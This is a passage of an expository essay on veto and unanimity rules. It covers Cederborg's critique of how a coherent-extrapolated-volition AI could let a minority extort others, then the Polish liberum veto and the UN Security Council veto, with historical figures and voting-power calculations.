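This is slightly worse than 0, so the other 99% would rather let the 1% use all the world's resources, and get nothing themselves, than take their chances with the lottery. The result depends on how bad the threatened harm is:

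| Harm compared with the best outcome | Value of the lottery to the 99% | The most they would concede |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 0.89 | 11% of the benefits |
| 50 times | 0.49 | 51% of the benefits |
| 100 times | −0.01 | all the benefits |
| 1,000 times | −9.01 | all the benefits, and harm 9 times as large |

In the last row, ordinary people's delegates would vote for an outcome that is terrible for them because the imaginary alternative is worse. Cederborg's fanatics use this to get everyone else punished, though less severely than in that alternative. The outcome can be arbitrarily bad as long as the AI can think of something far worse, which a superintelligence presumably could.

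A smaller group of fanatics needs a worse threat. One person in a thousand can take everything if the threatened harm is at least 999 times as bad as the best outcome is good. In general, a share *t* needs to threaten a harm at least (1 − *t*)/*t* times as large. The fanatics have this power, even though they would have no chance of winning a real vote, because the rule tells every other delegate to act as if they might win.

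The damage the same people could do depends on the baseline. If nothing changed without unanimous agreement, the 1% could block every improvement and demand most of the gains, but nobody would have to accept an outcome worse than the status quo. If the majority decided, the 1% could extract nothing, but 51% could mistreat the other 49%. This is a point in favour of the status quo as a default, at least where it is tolerable, because it limits what a holdout can threaten.

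Cederborg proposes giving each person a say over whether the AI counts other people's preferences about them. A preference about Steve would count only if it expressed concern for his well-being or if he would approve of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish him meets neither condition, so the AI would ignore it and their delegates would have nothing to threaten him with. In the example, if one of the fanatics "ruled", ordinary people would get 0 instead of −100. The lottery would then be worth 0.99 to ordinary people, and the 1% could extract at most about 1% of the benefits, matching their share of the population.

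This fixes the thought experiment, but much of the difficulty is now in deciding which preferences are about Steve. A wish to torture him clearly is, but it's less clear whether a wish to live in a world without his religion is, or a wish to build on the hill he can see from his window. If such wishes count, he gains a veto over a large part of other people's lives. Some fanatics may also believe that punishment is good for the people they punish. Cederborg thought that almost any common-sense reading of the terms would prevent the extortion, which is plausible for the extreme cases he had in mind. But the rule protects only the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates, so it wouldn't by itself stop someone from creating new minds to hurt them.

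Cederborg argued more broadly that any AI that does what a group wants is dangerous to the individuals in it, because one person among billions has almost no influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts. This claim goes further than the example shows. Yudkowsky's original proposal made it easier to prevent things than to bring them about, so a large minority that strongly objected to being harmed could have considerable influence, though a single person would still have very little.

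In reply, Yudkowsky rejected the random-dictator baseline but did not adopt Cederborg's rule. He added that people who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, weren't reliably smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition. He thought unenhanced humans probably shouldn't attempt it anyway.

A later reviewer of Cederborg's post found the criticism useful but doubted that a real superintelligence would have goals clean enough to analyse this way. The reviewer thought the extreme punishments had distracted some readers and suggested a smaller case. It has five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. By the same formula, if a spanking is four times as bad as the cake is good, the other four will give up all the cake to avoid a one-in-five chance that the sadist decides.

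## The liberum veto in Poland-Lithuania

From the second half of the seventeenth century until 1791, a single deputy in the parliament of Poland-Lithuania could end a session and cancel every law passed in it. This right was the *liberum veto*, Latin for "free veto". Gibbard named his oligarchies after it.

The parliament, called the Sejm, consisted of the king, a Senate of about 150 bishops and high officials, and a Chamber of Deputies. The Chamber had 170 members in 1569 and about 236 in the 1760s. Nobles, who made up about a tenth of the population, elected the king from 1573 onwards. They also chose the deputies at local assemblies called *sejmiki* and instructed them on what to accept.

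### Agreement before 1652

Nobles regarded one another as equals, whatever their wealth, and many thought that overruling the deputies of even one local assembly by majority vote violated that equality. Historians disagree about how strictly the early Sejm followed this principle. *Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research* (Czapliński, 1970) reports Konstanty Grzybowski's view that majority voting was becoming more common in the sixteenth century. *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej* (Zielińska) holds that the Sejm never adopted majority rule. *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto* (Lewandowska-Malec, 2025) argues that the Sejm didn't vote at all, but debated until nobody objected.

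In practice, opponents usually gave way. Other members tried to persuade them, put off the disputed question until the next session, or waited for them to fall silent. Under Sigismund I (1506–1548), a law could also be limited to the provinces that had accepted it. Deputies also had some freedom under their instructions. According to Lewandowska-Malec, local assemblies mostly instructed them to try to obtain something, and judged them on their efforts. The strict limits mainly concerned taxes.

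If an objector held firm, the Sejm could drop the disputed law and keep the rest. Czapliński quotes a diary of the 1611 session, in which members read the drafts aloud, crossed out and tore up the ones that met opposition, and kept 140. They then took leave of the king in harmony. In 1638, two deputies' objections were enough to remove some laws that a diarist considered very necessary.

Between 1572 and 1652, only 11 of parliament's 69 sessions ended without passing any laws, even though its members believed in unanimity.

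### From blocking a law to ending the session

In early 1652, the Sejm had reached its legal limit of about six weeks and wanted more time. Władysław Siciński, the deputy for Upytė in Lithuania, refused to allow an extension and left. He objected to the extension rather than to any particular law, though many people describe this as the first use of the liberum veto. A 1633 statute prohibited extensions, so he was within his rights, although the Sejm had often continued when everyone agreed. He was acting for the nobles of his district, who had lost a lawsuit against a powerful magnate.

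The speaker, Andrzej Maksymilian Fredro, upheld the objection even though Siciński did not come back. Lewandowska-Malec regards this ruling as the real break with custom. The Sejm worked by persuading its members, so the others would probably have negotiated with Siciński had he stayed. Once he had left, they could no longer persuade him and should have ignored his objection. In 1660, Fredro published a defence of the right to object, arguing that it let a minority protect the constitution from a rash majority.

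Siciński's refusal did so much damage because of the default. A session that ran out of time produced no laws, so anyone who could prevent an extension could destroy all the unfinished work without opposing any of it. Later changes made this easier:

- From 1666, the speaker had to suspend debate whenever a deputy objected, while the time allowed for the session kept running.
- In 1669, Adam Olizar, a deputy for Kyiv, broke up a session in Kraków before its time was up. Statutes of 1669 and 1673 turned the customary right of dissent into law.
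- In 1688, a session ended before the deputies had even elected a speaker.

The veto had become a right to stop the Sejm from doing useful work. Reformers tried to accept objections only if they had a basis in law, or only if deputies made them in front of the king and Senate, but neither limit held. Zielińska quotes the historian Władysław Konopczyński's sarcastic definition of the liberum veto, in which the objector needs no legal or public reason.

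### All the laws or none

In theory, all the laws of one session formed a single whole, and the king gave his assent to them together at the end. The Sejm of 1611 ignored this principle when it tore up some drafts and kept others. In the second half of the seventeenth century, the Sejm enforced it, so a firm objection to one law cancelled all the others too.

Suppose a session of the Sejm drafts 140 laws, and each independently has a 1% chance of meeting an objector who will not give way. If the Sejm drops only the disputed laws, it passes about 139 on average. If one objection voids all the laws, the session has only a 24% chance of passing any, and the average falls to 34.

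Bundling also gave deputies something to bargain with, so they could act as holdouts in the sense used earlier. In 1625, nobles of the Kraków region ordered their deputies to agree to nothing until the Sejm had settled a dispute over tax receipts. In 1650, a Calvinist deputy, Stanisław Chrząstowski, threatened to block all business, including the defence of the country, until the Sejm dealt with the position of religious dissenters.

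Combining measures into a package can also make agreement easier by letting parties trade one for another, as in the negotiations over the European constitutional treaty. But a deputy whose patron wanted the Sejm to fail had no interest in such trades.

### How often sessions failed

Zielińska counts the sessions that broke up in each reign up to 1696. For 1697 to 1762, Lukowski (1985), in *Towards Partition*, instead gives totals of sessions that passed no laws, based on Konopczyński's chronology of the Sejm.

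| King | Sessions | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigismund III (1587–1632) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Władysław IV (1632–1648) | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| John Casimir (1648–1668) | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Michael (1669–1673) | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| John III Sobieski (1674–1696) | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Augustus II and Augustus III (1697–1763) | 37 | 25 | 68% |

These rows add up to 51 failures in 127 sessions. That fits well with the usual total of 53 failures in about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, because the usual total also covers the years before Sigismund III. Czapliński counts 5 failures under Sigismund instead of 6, a difference too small to matter.

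The historian Jacek Jędruch attributed 32 of the 53 failures to the liberum veto. In the period Lukowski covers, deputies formally used the veto in 16 of the 25 failed sessions. The other nine failed because of filibusters or procedural difficulties. Someone who wanted to wreck a session could waste its limited time instead of using the veto, so counting formal vetoes understates the problem. These nine failures also suggest that abolishing the veto alone might not have been enough to make the Sejm work.

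The figures for Augustus II are less certain. A common count is 8 productive sessions out of 18. Lukowski counts 12 productive sessions under the two kings together, with only one, in 1736, under Augustus III, which implies 11 under Augustus II. The sources may define a separate session differently. They agree about Augustus III, under whom the central parliament passed no laws for almost three decades.

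The Polish king couldn't make general laws or raise new taxes without the Sejm, so when a veto broke up a session, power passed to the local assemblies, which great landowners often controlled. Trade also suffered. Successful sessions set common taxes and tried to standardise weights and measures, and in the year after one, rye prices tended to differ less between Polish cities.

### The price of one deputy

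The nobles' best argument for unanimity was that a king could buy a majority with offices and with profitable estates granted on easy terms. Czapliński, who studied about twenty sessions, takes this danger seriously and compares it with the way Robert Walpole secured majorities in the British Parliament. When Sigismund III openly called for an end to unanimity, the nobles responded by rebelling in 1606. According to Zielińska, they reasoned after 1652 that a lone objector might be the only deputy the king had failed to corrupt.

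But a rule that makes a law expensive to buy makes a failure cheap. In a chamber of 170 deputies, someone using bribery alone would need this many of them:

| Rule | To pass a law | To stop a law |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 86 | 85 |
| Unanimity | 170 | 1 |

The unanimity rule therefore protected the nobles from changes the king wanted, but it also let anyone who favored the status quo block the nobles' own reforms.

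The magnates, the richest noble families, were the first to benefit from the veto. Wars had impoverished many lesser nobles, who came to depend on magnates for support. Magnates could therefore dictate the instructions that local assemblies gave their deputies, including orders to break up the Sejm if it refused a demand. They had reason to fear a working Sejm because it might strengthen the king or a rival family. Two rival magnates could each prefer a failed session to one that the other controlled.

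Lukowski argues that deputies could use the veto so widely only because the magnate factions were roughly equal in strength. A dominant faction could presumably have pressured objectors or ignored them, as earlier majorities had sometimes done.

Foreign governments could use the same method. Russia dominated the country after defeating Sweden at Poltava in 1709. According to Zielińska, Russia and its ally Prussia then protected the veto to prevent reform. They encouraged the nobles' suspicion of the king and kept the magnates' quarrels alive. Jędruch credited Russia with 11 disrupted sessions between 1697 and 1763, and Prussia and France with seven each. The total of 25 exceeds the 16 formal vetoes in Lukowski's count, so it probably includes sessions that foreign agents disrupted by other means. More than one government may also have paid to disrupt the same session, and the royal court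 broke up some sessions itself.

*The Polish Nobles’ Democracy* describes Frederick II of Prussia, along with Montesquieu and Voltaire, as a well-known critic of the Polish system. His government nevertheless helped to preserve it.

### Defending the veto and getting round it

An ordinary Sejm could hardly abolish the veto, since any deputy could veto the attempt. This made the veto self-stable in Barberà and Jackson's sense. Few people tried in any case. Tazbir (2006) reports that Konopczyński could name just over a dozen advocates of parliamentary reform before 1791, only eight of whom wanted to abandon unanimity.

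Nobles could legally get around the unanimity rule by forming a *confederation*, a sworn league for a particular purpose. Forming one didn't require unanimity, and a Sejm that met as a confederation decided by majority. Sometimes all the members of an ordinary Sejm confederated so that nobody could use the veto.

Reformers planned to use this way around the veto in the 1740s, but Russia and Prussia threatened war. Poland-Lithuania had lacked a real army since 1717, so it couldn't ignore the threat. By then the veto was secure mainly because powerful neighbours would fight to keep it.

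The political climate changed after Augustus III died in 1763. Stanisław Konarski, a priest and educational reformer, had just published a four-volume attack on the veto. In 1764, Andrzej Zamoyski, a future chancellor, urged the Sejm to adopt majority voting and pointed out that Polish courts already used it. The Czartoryski family's party, backed by Russian troops, pushed through reforms to give the king and the Sejm more authority. Between 1764 and 1766, the Sejm introduced majority voting on most economic and tax questions and banned binding instructions from local assemblies.

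Conservatives and foreign powers resisted further change. The Cardinal Laws of 1768, a set of basic constitutional principles, protected the veto where it survived. The Russian government had helped the reformers into power, but it did not want them to create a state that could act independently. Russia, Prussia and Austria took the first large share of the country in 1772.

A confederated Sejm finally abolished the veto in the Constitution of 3 May 1791, which established majority rule. The most important matters required 75%, one of the figures Wicksell would suggest a century later. Two years after the constitution was adopted, another confederated Sejm met at Grodno under pressure from Russia and Prussia, undid the constitution and ratified a second partition of the country. A third partition in 1795 ended the state.

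Under the liberum veto, a single deputy could in principle have blocked ratification of the partition of 1793. The neighbouring powers had favoured unanimity when they wanted the Sejm to do nothing, but they used majority rule to get the partition ratified. A veto probably would not have saved the territory, since foreign armies could have taken it anyway.

### Did the veto destroy the state?

Many historians treat the veto as a major cause of the country's fall. The political scientist Grzegorz Ekiert argues that it weakened the monarchy, led to anarchy and left the country open to invasion. This case is most convincing when applied to the army. Enlarging the army required new taxes, which needed the Sejm's approval, but the Sejm passed almost nothing between 1717 and 1764, while neighbouring states were growing stronger.

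Lewandowska-Malec places more weight on other causes. Elected kings drew the country into wars for the sake of their own dynasties. A Swedish invasion in the 1650s, the loss of territory and repeated plagues ruined much of the economy. The poorer nobles who had once been independent became clients of the magnates. These disasters began around the time of Siciński's objection, so they can't all be effects of the veto. They help explain why a custom that had worked reasonably well stopped working.

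The timing of the partitions also counts against blaming them on the veto alone. The first came after the reforms of the 1760s, and the other two came after the veto was abolished. Poland's neighbours may have acted partly because the state was recovering. Even so, Poland would have been harder to divide if it had spent the previous fifty years building an army, and the veto was one of the main reasons it hadn't.

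Sweden's parliament, by comparison, adopted majority voting and freed its members from instructions between 1719 and 1723, according to Szijártó, Blockmans and Kontler in *Parliamentarism in Northern and East‑Central Europe in the Long Eighteenth Century*. A royal coup, the danger that Polish nobles feared most, ended the parliament's supremacy in 1772, the year of the first partition of Poland. Sweden kept its independence, but its geography and neighbours also differed from Poland's, so it is hard to say how much the voting rule contributed to that outcome.

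The veto had defenders, including John C. Calhoun. *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule* recounts that he used Poland as evidence that a government could work even with an extreme requirement for agreement. Czapliński's figures support him only for the period before 1652, when objectors usually gave way or blocked a single law. Under the later rule, one person could void all of a session's laws by leaving the chamber.

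Dalibor Roháč, an economist and political scientist, makes a broader defence in *It Is by Unrule That Poland Stands* (2008). He argues that the country's institutions protected nobles' freedom and property, accommodated religious diversity and limited the king's discretion. Elsewhere, he credits the liberum veto with an important part in this achievement. In the 2008 paper, he accepts that the veto weakened the state but argues that critics overemphasise this. He suggests that unanimity was in some respects the best voting rule for a society with deep religious divisions.

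The claim about the crown is well founded. Several kings tried to have a successor elected during their own lifetimes, which nobles saw as a step towards hereditary monarchy. Deputies broke up more sessions towards the end of a reign, as the next election approached, so at least some vetoes were part of this struggle. But the veto protected only nobles. Peasants had no deputies, and a weak central state could do little to protect them from their landlords.

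The evidence on religion is more mixed. Chrząstowski's threat in 1650 shows how a Protestant could use the need for consent to defend dissenters. But the nobles had promised one another religious peace in 1573, long before one deputy could end a session. In 1658, six years after Siciński's objection, the Sejm ordered the Polish Brethren, a small Protestant church that rejected the Trinity, to convert or leave. In 1733, it barred non-Catholics from serving as deputies. A veto can't protect a minority if the majority ignores its objections or if it has no seats.

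A general model by Li, Roland and Xie (2023) gives some support to the idea behind Roháč's argument. *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers* starts from the principle that people may fight over a government that has the power to persecute. In the model, only an individual veto against persecution removes this danger when a society has little cohesion. The model does not test what happened in Poland, and its veto is much narrower than the Polish one. A deputy with this narrower veto could have blocked the law against the Polish Brethren, but not a tax to pay for soldiers.

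## The veto in the UN Security Council

Only five of the UN Security Council's fifteen members have a veto, whereas every deputy in the Polish Sejm had one. The five are the permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 UN members has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council can authorise military force and impose sanctions that every UN member must apply.

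### Nine votes and no permanent member against

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter (United Nations, *Chapter V*), a substantive resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". One permanent member can therefore block it by voting no. Any seven members, even without a veto, can also block it by withholding their votes, because that leaves only eight possible votes in favour.

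The rule literally requires all five permanent members to vote in favour, but since its early years the Council has let resolutions pass when permanent members abstain. The International Court of Justice approved this practice in 1971. Resolution 2504 passed in 2020 with one permanent member in favour and four abstaining, the first such vote since 1973, according to SCProcedure, a website that updates a standard handbook on the Council's procedure.

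For an elected member, abstaining has the same effect as voting no, because a resolution needs nine yes votes however many of the Council's fifteen members vote. A permanent member can veto a resolution by voting no, but by abstaining it can let the resolution through without endorsing it.

Procedural decisions, such as what to put on the agenda, need nine votes and cannot be vetoed. In September 2026, Russia objected to holding a meeting on Iran under the chosen agenda item, but the Council met anyway. This exemption is weaker when members disagree about whether a question is procedural. Permanent members have sometimes vetoed that decision too, which the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) calls a "double veto".

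### Why the founders accepted the rule

In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the Council could block action. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the non-profit research organisation Security Council Report, says this led to gridlock. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed at Yalta in February 1945 to give a veto only to the permanent members of the new Security Council.

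The UN's founders gave the permanent members a veto for two main reasons. The League of Nations had faltered without the United States, so the founders wanted the strongest states to have a stake in its successor. The Council might also order military action, and the great powers would not risk their own forces on a decision they opposed. In a joint statement, the sponsoring governments said the permanent members could not be expected to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

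Many smaller states objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference later that year. Some thought it violated the equality of sovereign states, and others feared that naming permanent members would tie the UN to the balance of power in 1945. Australia's proposal to restrict the veto lost by twenty votes to ten, according to New World Encyclopedia's *United Nations Security Council*. Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation told the delegates that they could defeat the veto only by tearing up the Charter, then tore up his own copy.

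The smaller states thus had to accept the veto or have no UN, much as Oregon voters had to accept a budget or leave their schools with nothing. Their acceptance shows that they preferred a UN with a veto to no UN, but not that they thought the rule was fair.

The founders also argued about how many votes a decision should require. The Council originally had eleven members, and the American and Soviet papers proposed a simple majority of six. SCProcedure recounts that the British pointed out that the five permanent members would then need only one other vote, leaving elected members with little influence. The founders settled on seven.

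### Vetoes by state

The UN's list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, gives the date, draft and meeting record of each veto. SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) records 320 vetoes by 7 April 2026, which blocked 265 proposals. This table adds China and Russia's joint veto of 17 September and Russia's veto of 30 October. The totals are minimums because there may have been other vetoes after April.

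| Permanent member | All vetoes | On applications to join the UN | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 158 | 51 | 44 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 2 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 323 | 60 | 91 |

States use the veto when they expect to lose the vote. The Soviet Union cast many vetoes in the UN's first two decades, when most members sided with the West. The United States cast none until 1970, by which time dozens of former colonies had joined and the majority had shifted. It has since used the veto most often to protect Israel. Since 2011, vetoes have blocked 18 drafts on Syria. Russia vetoed all of them, and China joined it on ten.

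Vetoes became less common after the Cold War and then more common again. Permanent members blocked ten drafts in the 1990s, but 37 between 2015 and 2024. The seven drafts they blocked in 2024 were the most in any year since 1986.

One permanent member can block a proposal that all fourteen other members of the Security Council vote for. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments cast in formal Security Council* (2025) lists thirteen such vetoes between 1990 and September 2025. The United States cast nine, Russia three and China one.

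### What three recent vetoes left in place

On 18 September 2025, the United States vetoed a draft resolution that the other fourteen members of the Council had voted for. The draft called for an immediate and lasting ceasefire in Gaza, the release of all hostages and an end to restrictions on aid. The United States had vetoed four other ceasefire drafts since the war began in October 2023, according to Global Issues' *Security Council* (2025). Without a resolution, the Council demanded nothing new of either side, and the fighting continued. A ceasefire followed in October after negotiations led by the United States. It is unclear whether the resolution would have brought one sooner, since the parties might have ignored it.

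On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to keep a panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on Iran. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that eleven members voted for it and two abstained. The panel ended because its mandate ran only until 26 September, but the veto did not lift the sanctions themselves. The British government told the Assembly that they remained binding because they had no expiry date, Newsroom America reports. Russia argued that they had lapsed in 2025.

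The third case concerns Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco annexed in 1975. The UN had kept a peacekeeping mission there for 35 years, partly to prepare a referendum on the territory's future that never took place. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, describes two votes on 30 October 2026, the day before the mission's mandate expired:

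| Draft | When the peacekeeping mission would end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American, endorsing autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty | 30 April 2027 | Russia vetoed it |
| Russian, extending the existing mandate | 31 October 2027 | 3 in favour, 1 against, 11 abstentions |
| Neither passes | 31 October 2026 | This happened |

*Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that Russia vetoed the American draft, which had eleven votes. The United States voted against the Russian draft, but its vote didn't count as a veto because the draft fell six votes short. Both drafts would have kept the UN mission in Western Sahara for at least another six months, yet the mission ended the next day. Morocco kept its hold on the territory, and a 2025 resolution that favoured its autonomy plan remained in force.

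In two of these three cases, the veto ended something the UN was already doing. A permanent member can stop the Council from starting a new mission, and it can also end an existing one by vetoing the renewal of its mandate.

### Drafts that never reach a vote

A government that expects a veto may weaken its draft resolution or abandon it. Diplomats call this a *hidden* or *pocket veto*. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where explicit or implied veto threats prevented meaningful action against atrocities.

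Such threats are hard to count. A written record exists only if a government circulates its draft as a Council document, and governments usually do that only when the draft has a reasonable chance of success. Security Council Report proposes that a university or think tank regularly interview members and record who threatened a veto, how, and what the draft contained. Even then, diplomats may disagree about whether a remark was a threat.

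The official count can also overstate how often vetoes stop serious proposals, because governments sometimes force a vote on a hopeless draft to embarrass whoever will block it. Russia told the General Assembly in 2022 that a veto is often "the consequence of a tactical struggle in the Council". Russia had an obvious interest in that explanation, but a record of vetoes doesn't show which drafts were serious and which were put forward to be vetoed.

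Comparing states is also difficult because one veto is enough to block a draft. Britain abstained on several Gaza drafts that the United States vetoed in 2023 and 2024, so it did not need to decide whether it would have used its own veto if the United States had not.

### Measuring the power of a veto

In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik estimated how much power the veto gives. They imagined the members joining a proposal's supporters one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the *pivotal* member is the one who gives the proposal enough support to pass by joining. A member's power is the share of orders in which it is pivotal.

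At that time, a proposal needed the votes of all five permanent members and at least two of the six elected ones. An elected member was pivotal only if it joined after all five permanent members and exactly one other elected member. This happened so rarely that the five permanent members had 98.7% of the power and the six elected members shared 1.3%.

The figure depends on the method. John Banzhaf's later index ignores the order in which members vote and counts the combinations of votes in which one member could change the result by switching sides. In today's Council, the ten elected members together hold 1.9% of the power by Shapley and Shubik's index and 16.5% by Banzhaf's. Both indices give the permanent members most of the power, but the results differ enough that a percentage should be quoted with the name of its index.

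If each of the Security Council's fifteen members tossed a coin to vote yes or no, a proposal would get at least nine yes votes 30% of the time. If passing also required a yes from all five permanent members, it would pass only 2.6% of the time.

These calculations describe only the voting rule. In practice, members don't vote at random, and the permanent members often agree. The calculations also leave out abstention, so they count the vote on Resolution 2504 as a failure. They can't show how many wars or sanctions the veto has prevented.

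### A veto over removing the veto

Under Article 108, a Charter amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly, or 129 of its 193 members. Two-thirds of UN members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each of the five can block an amendment that would remove its veto. This makes the rule self-stable, like the liberum veto. The Poles could get round the liberum veto by forming a confederation, but the Charter has no equivalent procedure for amendments.

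Permanent members have even stronger protection against Charter amendments than the veto in Article 27(3) gives them against resolutions. If a permanent member does nothing, a resolution can still pass with nine other votes, but an amendment fails, so the member's government never has to defend a no vote.

Two permanent seats have changed holders without an amendment to the UN Charter. The People's Republic of China took over China's seat from the government in Taiwan in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat when the Soviet Union broke up. The number of vetoes stayed the same in both cases.

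### What the 1965 enlargement changed

The Council has been enlarged once. By the end of 1963, the UN had grown from 51 members to more than 110, mainly because former colonies had joined, and the Assembly voted to add four elected seats. Of the five permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five had nevertheless ratified the amendment by August 1965.

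| | Before | Since 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 | 15 |
| Votes needed | 7 | 9 |
| Elected members needed if all five permanent members vote yes | 2 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Elected members needed to block | 5 of 6 | 7 of 10 |
| Elected members' combined power (Shapley and Shubik's method) | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Power of each elected member | 0.22% | 0.19% |

More countries could now serve on the Council, and a smaller share of the elected members could block a proposal. But the elected members still couldn't override a veto, and each elected seat carried slightly less power. The permanent members could accept the change because they lost almost nothing by it. They had opposed it in the Assembly two years earlier, which suggests that a permanent member may come to accept a reform it first opposed, at least if the reform leaves the veto alone.

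Governments have negotiated over further Council reform in a General Assembly forum since 2009. They disagree about which countries should get permanent seats and whether new permanent members should have a veto, and some want to abolish the veto. In the *Pact for the Future* of September 2024, they promised to intensify talks on the veto, including limits on its scope and use. Security Council Report judged in March 2026 that an amendment on the veto was unlikely in the near to medium term. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (October 2026) still described Council reform as "a work in progress".

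Enlarging the Council could make it fairer but less able to act. If each of the five veto holders independently objected to one proposal in ten, 59% of proposals would face no objection. If six more countries gained a veto and objected at the same rate, that share would fall to 31%. Real objections aren't independent, but each extra veto still narrows the range of possible changes unless its holder wants much the same as the existing holders.

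### Taking the matter to the General Assembly

Since nobody has a veto in the Assembly, governments have often turned to it when the Council is deadlocked. In November 1950, during a deadlock over the Korean War, the Assembly adopted the *Uniting for Peace* resolution, which lets it recommend collective measures, including armed force, if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. Nine Council members can refer a dispute to the Assembly, and the veto does not apply because the referral is procedural. A majority of the Assembly can also call an emergency session, but a recommendation then needs two-thirds of those voting.

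The procedure had its greatest success in 1956. After Israel invaded Egypt that October, Britain and France vetoed two draft resolutions on the invasion, then attacked Egypt too. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the first UN peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew, though American financial pressure probably mattered more to them than the Assembly's vote.

By the end of 2025, the Council had referred eight deadlocked situations to the Assembly in this way, and the Assembly had used the procedure on its own initiative five times. It has recommended force only once, in Korea in 1951, and lawyers still dispute whether it was merely confirming what the Council had already decided. UN members don't have to follow its recommendations. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Assembly deplored the invasion but could not impose sanctions. It did recommend a register of war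 damage, and the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, set one up six months later.

The Assembly can act without Uniting for Peace. In 2016, after repeated vetoes on Syria, it created a body to collect evidence of serious crimes there for future trials. The Assembly could do this without the Council because the work needed money and staff but no power to compel a government.

### Making veto holders answer for their votes

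Liechtenstein proposed Resolution 76/262, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in April 2022. It requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the subject. Members that cast the veto may speak first. They don't have to explain their vote, but as of March 2026 all of them had chosen to speak.

France, Britain and the United States co-sponsored the resolution. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier and vetoed a draft resolution on the invasion, so supporting the debates was a way to criticise Russia. France and Britain had not used a veto since 1989, so they risked little.

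The General Assembly's debates on vetoes have made them more public but no less frequent. Vetoes blocked seven drafts in 2024, the second full year of the new rule. The mission in Western Sahara had already closed when the debate on Russia's veto stopped on 11 November 2026. The debate had lasted two days, speakers were still waiting, and there was no date for resuming, according to *La Asamblea General deja sin concluir el debate sobre el veto ruso* (2026), an article by No te olvides del Sahara Occidental on a campaign website.

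Voluntary promises to limit the veto have achieved less. In 2015, France and Mexico asked the permanent members to give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. 107 states have supported the idea, including France but no other permanent member. A code of conduct from the same year asks every Council member not to vote against credible drafts to stop or prevent such crimes, and 130 states support it, including France and Britain. China, Russia and the United States, the three permanent members that still use the veto, have signed neither.

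Article 27(3) of the Charter also limits the veto, by requiring a member that is party to a dispute to abstain from decisions about its peaceful settlement. Members obeyed this rule eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar counted 16 violations between 1952 and 1990, and compliance has been very rare since 1960. Several governments argue that Russia should have abstained on Ukraine. Not everyone agrees on what counts as a dispute, and the rule does not cover decisions on sanctions or military force. The Council also has no easy way to enforce it against a member that can veto the attempt.

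### Does the veto keep the peace?

Defenders argue that the veto keeps the great powers inside the UN and prevents the Council from backing a war against one of them. The first claim has some support. The United States never joined the League of Nations, and Japan, Germany and Italy left it, while no permanent member has left the UN.

The Korean War is the best evidence that the veto helps keep the Council from backing wars between great powers. In 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat, so it could not veto resolutions to help South Korea resist a North Korean invasion. The UN-backed force ended up fighting Chinese troops, and Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. This is the closest the Council has come to backing a war between great powers. But one war is limited evidence, and fear of nuclear weapons may explain the later restraint at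 least as well as the veto does.

Defenders of the veto can also point out that some vetoes block less than they seem to. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, which would otherwise have passed with eleven votes. Even if the resolution had passed, other states would still have had to find a way to make a nuclear power withdraw.

The argument that the veto prevents war between great powers is much weaker when the veto protects an ally. Between 1974 and 1981, Britain, France and the United States, which had strong economic ties with South Africa, jointly vetoed ten draft resolutions on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia. Other states could probably have imposed wider sanctions without starting such a war.

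Russia argues that the veto makes members compromise. In July 2022, it blocked a twelve-month extension of cross-border aid to Syria, and days later the Council agreed to the six months Russia wanted. The compromise was largely on the veto holder's terms, as bargaining theory would predict when other members have no veto. A year later, Russia blocked another renewal, and the authorisation lapsed.

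The earlier formula for choosing a threshold suggests a stricter test. If members count equally, one opponent should be able to stop fourteen supporters only if it would lose more than fourteen times as much as each of them would gain. A permanent member could easily meet that condition when vetoing a war against itself. Russia does not seem to have come close in 2015, when it vetoed a draft resolution marking twenty years since the Srebrenica genocide, nor does the United States in 2024, when it vetoed Palestine's application for UN membership.

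In 1945, smaller states wanted to exclude the peaceful settlement of disputes from the veto. The great powers replied that even a mild decision might start a chain of events that ended in the use of force. This argument is plausible for a finding that a country has attacked its neighbour, but not for most applications to join the UN. Limiting the veto to sanctions and military action would preserve most of its value as a safeguard against war, but would require a Charter amendment, which any of the five permanent members could block.

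## Rules that reduce the advantage of the status quo

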